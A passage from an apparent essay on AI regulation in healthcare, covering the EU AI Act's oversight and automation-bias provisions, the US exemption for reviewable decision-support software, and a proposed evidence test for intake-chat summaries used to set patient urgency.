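The EU AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) summarises Articles 13 to 15 as covering information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 14, on oversight, names automation bias and calls for systems that let overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. It doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and training alone did not protect the physicians in Pakistan.

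US law instead exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For a diagnosis drawn from an intake chat, that basis is what the patient said, so a doctor who gets the summary without the transcript can hardly review it. Providing the transcript makes review possible, but the studies above give little reason to assume that a busy doctor will read it.

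Mukundan and colleagues propose a stricter test. An institution would have to state the exact claim it relies on, give the evidence for it, and say in advance what happens if the evidence fails. For an intake tool, a comparison with transcripts can support the claim that "the summary reflects what the patient typed." The claim that "the summary is complete enough to set the patient's urgency" also depends on the questions the software didn't ask, so it needs evidence from patients whose diagnosis doctors later established. If that evidence didn't support the claim, the clinic might keep the summaries but stop using the urgency level to book appointments, and review the patients it had already told to wait.
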